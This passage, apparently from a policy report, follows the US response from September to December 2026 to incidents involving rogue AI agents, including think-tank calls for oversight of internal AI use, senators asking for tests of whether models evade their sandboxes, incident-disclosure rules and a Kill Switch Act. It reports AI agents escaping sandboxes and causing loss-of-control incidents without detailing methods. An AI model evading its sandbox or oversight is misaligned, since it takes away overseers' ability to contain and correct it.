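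CSIS had less of a record on the subject than CSET. Its event and Mehta's commentary show that the Wadhwani AI Center's director was willing to devote a full afternoon to it when news coverage made that easy. Whether the center keeps working on the subject will depend on projects that take longer than a few months. CSET, for example, took six months to turn its July 2025 workshop on automated AI research into a report.

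A break-in also draws attention to the kind of danger behind it, because it has a date, a victim and a company that must explain itself. Passive loss of control builds up gradually and may never produce a comparable event, so responses to the July attacks are a poor measure of how seriously anyone takes that risk.

### From September to December

The calls for an investigation and for oversight of internal use soon spread beyond the two centers. In September, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh 2026) urged Congress to examine the systemic failures with regulation in mind. A week later, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh 2026) made nearly the same point as Toner, that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Both pieces came from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute known for its work on voting and democracy,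 so the argument did not depend on a national security outlook.

In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the Trump administration for federal safety standards and more rigorous testing, including tests of whether models evade their sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

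After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The guidance on control incidents that NIST, the NSA and CISA published that month was voluntary. On November 30, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

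In late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on November 18, wanted to pass it before the end of the year and was also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Trahan's office had published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state laws in force. The original would have barred states from adding obligations on audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill text for that change had not yet appeared.
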